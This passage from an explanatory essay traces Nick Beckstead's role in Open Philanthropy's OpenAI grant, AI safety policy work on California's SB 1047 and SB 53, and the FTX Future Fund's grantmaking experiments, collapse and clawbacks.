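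When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, the foundation proposed a partnership, which mattered more than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because nobody could plan well ten years ahead, staying close to such a company and being able to react seemed better than committing to one line of research. The foundation also hoped the partnership would make safety a more respectable career for leading AI researchers.

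Beckstead handled one AI grant himself, even though other staff ran the AI programme. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) lists him as the investigator for a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the institute (MIRI), which studied AI alignment but was not trying to build powerful AI. OpenAI received eight times as much, also over three years.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement rather than money. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, and he called the exchange "mutual validation". The grant's supporters could accept much of this description, since they wanted safety and AI research to become more respectable together, but the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI deserved the endorsement.

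The foundation had also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could therefore give the foundation's judgement less weight, but the disclosure did not give them an independent assessment.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would be very important, but there is much less evidence that the board seat gave it useful control. Defenders of the grant say that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that one director's effect is always hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had moved to CSET, joined that year and in November 2023 voted with a majority of the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors revolted,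 Altman was back within a week, and Toner lost her seat. By then even a majority of the board could not govern the company, and the grant had come with only one vote.

### Who benefits when safety researchers join AI companies?

Critics complain that field-building has supplied staff and legitimacy to the companies whose race it was supposed to make safer, and the OpenAI grant is one example. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky now works there. Joe Carlsmith, who had been at Open Philanthropy since 2019, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models.

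The path can begin much earlier. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a Harvard student who received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about extinction risk, in his first year. He attended workshops, ran the university's AI safety group, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to. The essay presents this as a success.

Williams (2026) disagrees in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. His article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that the Center for AI Safety launched in 2025. Beckstead was once the centre's policy lead, so this is a disagreement among people who worry about AI risk.

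Nate Soares, who ran MIRI when it received Beckstead's grant, makes a related objection to the companies' leaders. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says their defence is that they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is not certain that this is wrong, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary, and he thinks Anthropic falls short.

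The best reply is that some safety work can be done well only inside an AI company. Staff can study the company's strongest models before release, change how it trains them and object to a launch. Carlsmith's job is a good example, since somebody will decide how Claude should behave, and a philosopher who has spent years thinking about AI risk is a reasonable choice. If every researcher worried about AI risk refused to join, the companies would hire people who worried less about it.

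This argument works only if safety staff change what a company does more than they help it compete. That is hard to judge even for a single piece of research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues helped develop a way of training AI systems from human judgements, partly as a step towards alignment. The method made models better behaved but also much easier to sell, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which started a commercial race.

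Headcounts only partly support the critics. In the 2025 count, about 85 technical safety researchers, or one in seven, work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Even if the real number is twice as high, most safety researchers work elsewhere. But the count leaves out people who entered the field through a safety programme and now work on making models more capable, and critics worry about them most.

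Money complicates the case for working inside an AI company. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company or seeing its shares fall, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when an honest finding that a model was unsafe might cost him a fortune. Refusing the shares would remove that conflict, but not the ordinary reluctance to fall out with an employer and friends.

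The same conflict could soon affect people who never work for an AI company. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects much more funding for safety to come from Anthropic's staff and investors, and sees that as a reason to train people now. Others fear that a field dependent on this money would favour technical research over laws or protests that might reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. In 2017, Beckstead treated a shortage of people as the obstacle and said little about whom they would depend on for funding.

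### Beckstead's own move into policy

Beckstead took the kind of job he had recommended to others. After the Future Fund closed, he worked on AI policy, including at the Center for AI Safety. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. (In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help draft and promote it.) Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Beckstead then co-founded the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

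SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a safety report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a fine would hurt mostly through bad publicity. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which suggests that a leading developer could accept its requirements. The state can punish a company for breaking its own safety plan, but it cannot reject a plan for being too weak.

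## What did the FTX Future Fund try, and why did it fail?

The Future Fund tried to find faster ways to give away very large sums, and it failed because its only donor was running a fraud. It lasted about nine months, which was too short to learn whether its methods worked. According to press reports, the donor's former colleagues had told Beckstead years earlier that the donor was dishonest, although none of them foresaw the fraud.

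The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who started FTX in 2019 and was a billionaire by 2021. He had been involved in effective altruism since his student days, when MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, talked to him about choosing a career. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run Bankman-Fried's foundation in November 2021. MacAskill later recalled that Bankman-Fried planned to give about $100 million over the next year and many billions later (Clearer Thinking podcast, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, 2024). MacAskill became an unpaid adviser and pushed for a name without "FTX", because he thought it unwise to tie a foundation to a cryptocurrency company.

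The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as the part of the foundation concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. Its main aim that year was to test new ways of giving at scale. Under the usual method, staff investigate each grant, so a funder can increase its giving only as fast as it adds staff.

### Three ways of giving

The first results appeared after four months, in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). The fund had made 262 grants and investments through three channels:

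- In regranting, the fund gave outside individuals budgets from which they recommended grants themselves. More than 100 regrantors had between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Staff checked their recommendations mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and typically approved them within 72 hours.
- In the open call, anybody could apply during a three-week window. The fund published lists of projects it hoped to see and received over 1,700 applications.
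- Staff also made grants to projects they already knew about and thought were good.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 15% |

Staff therefore gave out more than half the money in the conventional way, through 25 decisions. AI received $20 million, less than biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million), although the fund's leader had put AI and pandemics at the top of his list. A few large grants determine these totals. Staff made only one AI grant, of $5 million. A regrantor recommended another $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Without that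 grant, AI's share of the regranted money would fall from 35% to about 23%. Some of the money for effective altruism also helped to recruit people who might later work on AI.

### What the team thought of the results

The team liked regranting best. Most of the grants went to opportunities the team would not otherwise have known about, and each dollar took less than half as much staff time as in the open call. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and Leach, the kind of recruit Beckstead had asked for in 2017, went into biosecurity policy instead of joining the firm.

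Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. If so, the regrantors were mainly useful for finding projects, since their judgement rarely differed from the staff's. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

The fund did not publish a list of regrantors, and readers of the update disagreed about whether it should. Publishing the names would have encouraged people to flatter regrantors and write applications to please a particular one. Without a list, people who already knew a regrantor had an advantage. The open call had partly made up for that, but it was not due to run again for some months.

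The open call went somewhat worse than the team expected. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside the movement, but most of the promising applications came from people already in effective altruism or already working on the same problems. One reader pointed out that three weeks is very little time to design a new organisation while working full-time. The fund had also asked for projects that could grow very large, and some applicants responded by requesting tens or hundreds of millions of dollars up front.

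Reviewing applications took about twice as long as planned, mostly because of borderline cases. The fund accepted 4% of applications overall. First reviewers gave 20% of all applications at least six out of ten, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or about 61. Another 23% of applications scored between four and six. The published percentages imply that these 390 or so applications produced about five grants. Rejecting them at once would have saved enough work to be worth losing those grants, unless the grants were unusually good.

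The team thought that the staff-led grants were good but that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway.

These were early opinions from the people who had designed the programme, about grants that were at most a few months old. A better test was possible because the team had partly randomised who received a regranting budget and who could only make recommendations. One reader also suggested returning years later to compare applicants just above and just below the funding line. The team planned a systematic review when the regranting trial ended in the autumn, but FTX failed a few weeks after that, leaving nobody with the staff or money to finish the evaluation.

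Some of the AI projects produced what they had promised. AI Impacts published its new survey of AI researchers in August 2022, and Elicit became a separate company in 2023. But no one has published a comparison of the AI projects the fund supported with those it rejected, so the fund's most original idea remains largely untested.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, a leaked balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, led customers to doubt that FTX could pay them. An exchange is supposed to keep its customers' money available, but FTX had let Alameda use it. When customers tried to withdraw their deposits, more than $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues pleaded guilty to fraud, a jury convicted him in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

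The fund's staff and MacAskill resigned as FTX collapsed. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for their work. They expected that many grantees would not receive the money the fund had promised them.

### What Beckstead had heard

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In April 2018 she and three other managers asked him to resign. He refused, and they left with about half of the 30 employees. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, describes a document the managers prepared for the confrontation. They accused him in it of "misreporting numbers" and of lying for his own gain.

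Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky around that time. The complaints about Bankman-Fried included dishonesty, inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and taking sole ownership of a company he had agreed to share. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported that the centre's trustees considered allegations about his business ethics in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the centre's American branch until 2019.

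Semafor relied on one unnamed person for its account of the trustees' discussion and did not report what each trustee knew. Most of TIME's sources were also anonymous, but its reporters saw emails and the managers' document, and Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, spoke on the record. None of those who raised concerns said they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of the fraud.

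Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Effective Ventures is the later name of the umbrella charity where he was already a trustee in 2017. After the collapse he took no part in its decisions about FTX, and in August 2023 he left its British and American boards. In his statement, he explained that he could contribute too little while excluded from so much of their business, and he did not mention the warnings. One critic asked in response why he had stayed for nine months.

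The investigation finished a month later. Zach Robinson, the chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity, reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that the law firm Mintz had interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this summary. Effective Ventures published no further details, citing legal privilege and promises of confidentiality. According to Effective Ventures (2024), Britain's charity regulator also found no wrongdoing and praised the trustees for protecting the charity's assets. Neither finding shows what Beckstead heard in 2018 or what he did about it.

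MacAskill writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that people who had left Alameda described Bankman-Fried as reckless and a bad manager, and expected the firm to fail. When it prospered instead, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some of them seemed to agree, since former critics traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or became regrantors, and an investor involved in the dispute congratulated Beckstead on his new job.

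One reader noticed that MacAskill's account is mostly about competence, whereas TIME's sources say they complained about honesty. The difference matters because commercial success can show that a man is a better manager than people thought, but it is weak evidence of whether he lies. Another reader doubted that the critics' return proved much, since people had a financial reason to stay close to FTX.

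### Was the fraud foreseeable?

FTX's collapse probably wasn't foreseeable, at least in any detail. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year. Large investment firms had bought shares in the company, and employees close to its leaders kept their own savings there. MacAskill now thinks it was a mistake to take comfort from the investors, who often have little reason to look for fraud.

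Some of the 2018 complaints resemble the later crime. Bouscal told TIME that Bankman-Fried had treated all of Alameda's money as "one pool", and regulators later accused him of mixing FTX customers' money with Alameda's. But Alameda had no exchange customers in 2018, and as a commenter on MacAskill's post observed, a firm that trades with its own capital does not normally divide it into separate pools. The early complaint was therefore better evidence of poor bookkeeping than of theft.

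A collapse was easier to foresee than a fraud. In November 2021, another commenter estimated a 10% chance per year that customers would lose money, and the following March he put it at 5%. He was thinking of hackers and bad investments. He still lost some of his own savings. He had told one person about several of his concerns, but that person later could not remember most of them.

### Did the warnings call for safeguards?

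A donor can be too dishonest to trust without checks long before anyone can prove a crime. MacAskill thinks that gathering more opinions about Bankman-Fried's character would have helped a little. Knowing that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped much more. Beckstead was about to run Bankman-Fried's foundation, so he had good reason to ask about all three, but he has not said whether he did.

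Before FTX collapsed, American prosecutors had already charged another cryptocurrency donor to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism then hired a firm to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, but those checks evidently did not stop it from accepting millions from Bankman-Fried. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Robinson describes an umbrella charity that had outgrown its management. In mid-2022 the charity had about a dozen projects, one in-house lawyer and no chief executive. It adopted a formal process for checking donors' backgrounds only after FTX collapsed.

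The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had heard from many people that Bankman-Fried lied more than most, but he accepted a grant because he thought it was all right to take money from people he considered immoral. Although he didn't predict a fraud, he preferred another lender when Lightcone needed a loan to buy property, because a long relationship with FTX seemed riskier than a gift.

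Taking Bankman-Fried's money also helped him. Ryan Carey, a critic within the movement, argues that Bankman-Fried's reputation for philanthropy helped him avoid suspicion. A well-run foundation led by respected philosophers made him look trustworthy, including to people deciding where to keep their savings. Beckstead could not have known how much harm that would do, but he had more reason than most people to be careful about publicly associating himself with a donor.

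### Should one donor have carried so much?

Bankman-Fried's wealth was mostly in his own companies and their tokens, so anything that ruined FTX would also end the fund. If the risk of collapse is 10% each year, a charity counting on three years of payments has a 27% chance of losing its donor in that time (1 − 0.9³). At 1.3% a year, the chance is about 4%. A charity might reasonably accept a 4% risk, but at 27% it should have reserves or a second funder.

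Open Philanthropy also relied mainly on one fortune, but the Future Fund was more fragile because its donor's business was young, lightly regulated and still the main source of his wealth. In mid-2022, after cryptocurrency prices had fallen, Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he wanted to give less than planned. This caused little alarm because he still intended to give about $100 million over the next year.

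The fund could have limited its promises to money it already held in a separate account. The June update mentions more than $100 million "set aside" for regrantors, but the team could not honour its existing commitments in November, so this was presumably a budget rather than cash that FTX could not access. Separate accounts would have spared many grantees a broken promise, though the bankrupt company could still have demanded the money back.

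### What it cost the grantees

The fund gave away more than $160 million, according to TIME. Some grantees had to worry about repaying money they had already spent. A Reuters report summarised by ABI, the American Bankruptcy Institute, described university researchers who were trying to repay their grants before a court could order it, and others who never received the grants they were promised. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost funding, and so took on part of the cost.

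Organisations working on AI risk were among those affected:

- The Alignment Research Center, which had received $1.25 million, said soon after the collapse that it would return the money.
- BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, returned all its FTX funds after settlement talks.
- The Center for AI Safety had received at least $6.5 million in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX's new managers were asking a court to make it hand over records of the payments.

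Effective Ventures paid back $26,786,503, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It used money that had come from FTX or that other donors had agreed to provide for the repayment. It also decided to spin off its projects, including 80,000 Hours, as independent organisations and to close down.

Anthropic's $500 million from FTX was an investment, and *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* lists it separately from the Future Fund's grants. It was about four times as large as everything the fund had given away by June. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

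### Can FTX still demand the money back?

A clawback is a bankrupt company's legal demand that recipients return money it paid out before it failed. American law lets the company's estate challenge some payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and others made up to two years before if they unfairly deprived creditors. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX failed, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

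The estate went after the largest donations first. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them, and decided that the smallest grants would cost more to recover than they were worth. The cut-off was not clear to recipients, and some people with grants below $50,000 still received demands.

*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new American lawsuits passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. Most grantees who had not been sued by then are probably safe, although the post mentions a remote risk for people with large grants in other countries. One recipient of a small grant gave all of it to charity after the deadline.

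Suits filed before the deadline can continue. The trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors sued Goodly Labs, a research non-profit, which asked for the suit to be dismissed. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued an order on that request in February 2026. The fund's 2022 list includes $500,000 for Public Editor, a Goodly Labs project that labels misinformation in news articles.

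The trust has also fought over money that never passed through the fund. In January 2026 it lost a case against Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former FTX employee who wanted $650,000 of his unpaid bonus to go to 1Day Sooner, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) reported that the trust filed notice of an appeal the same week.
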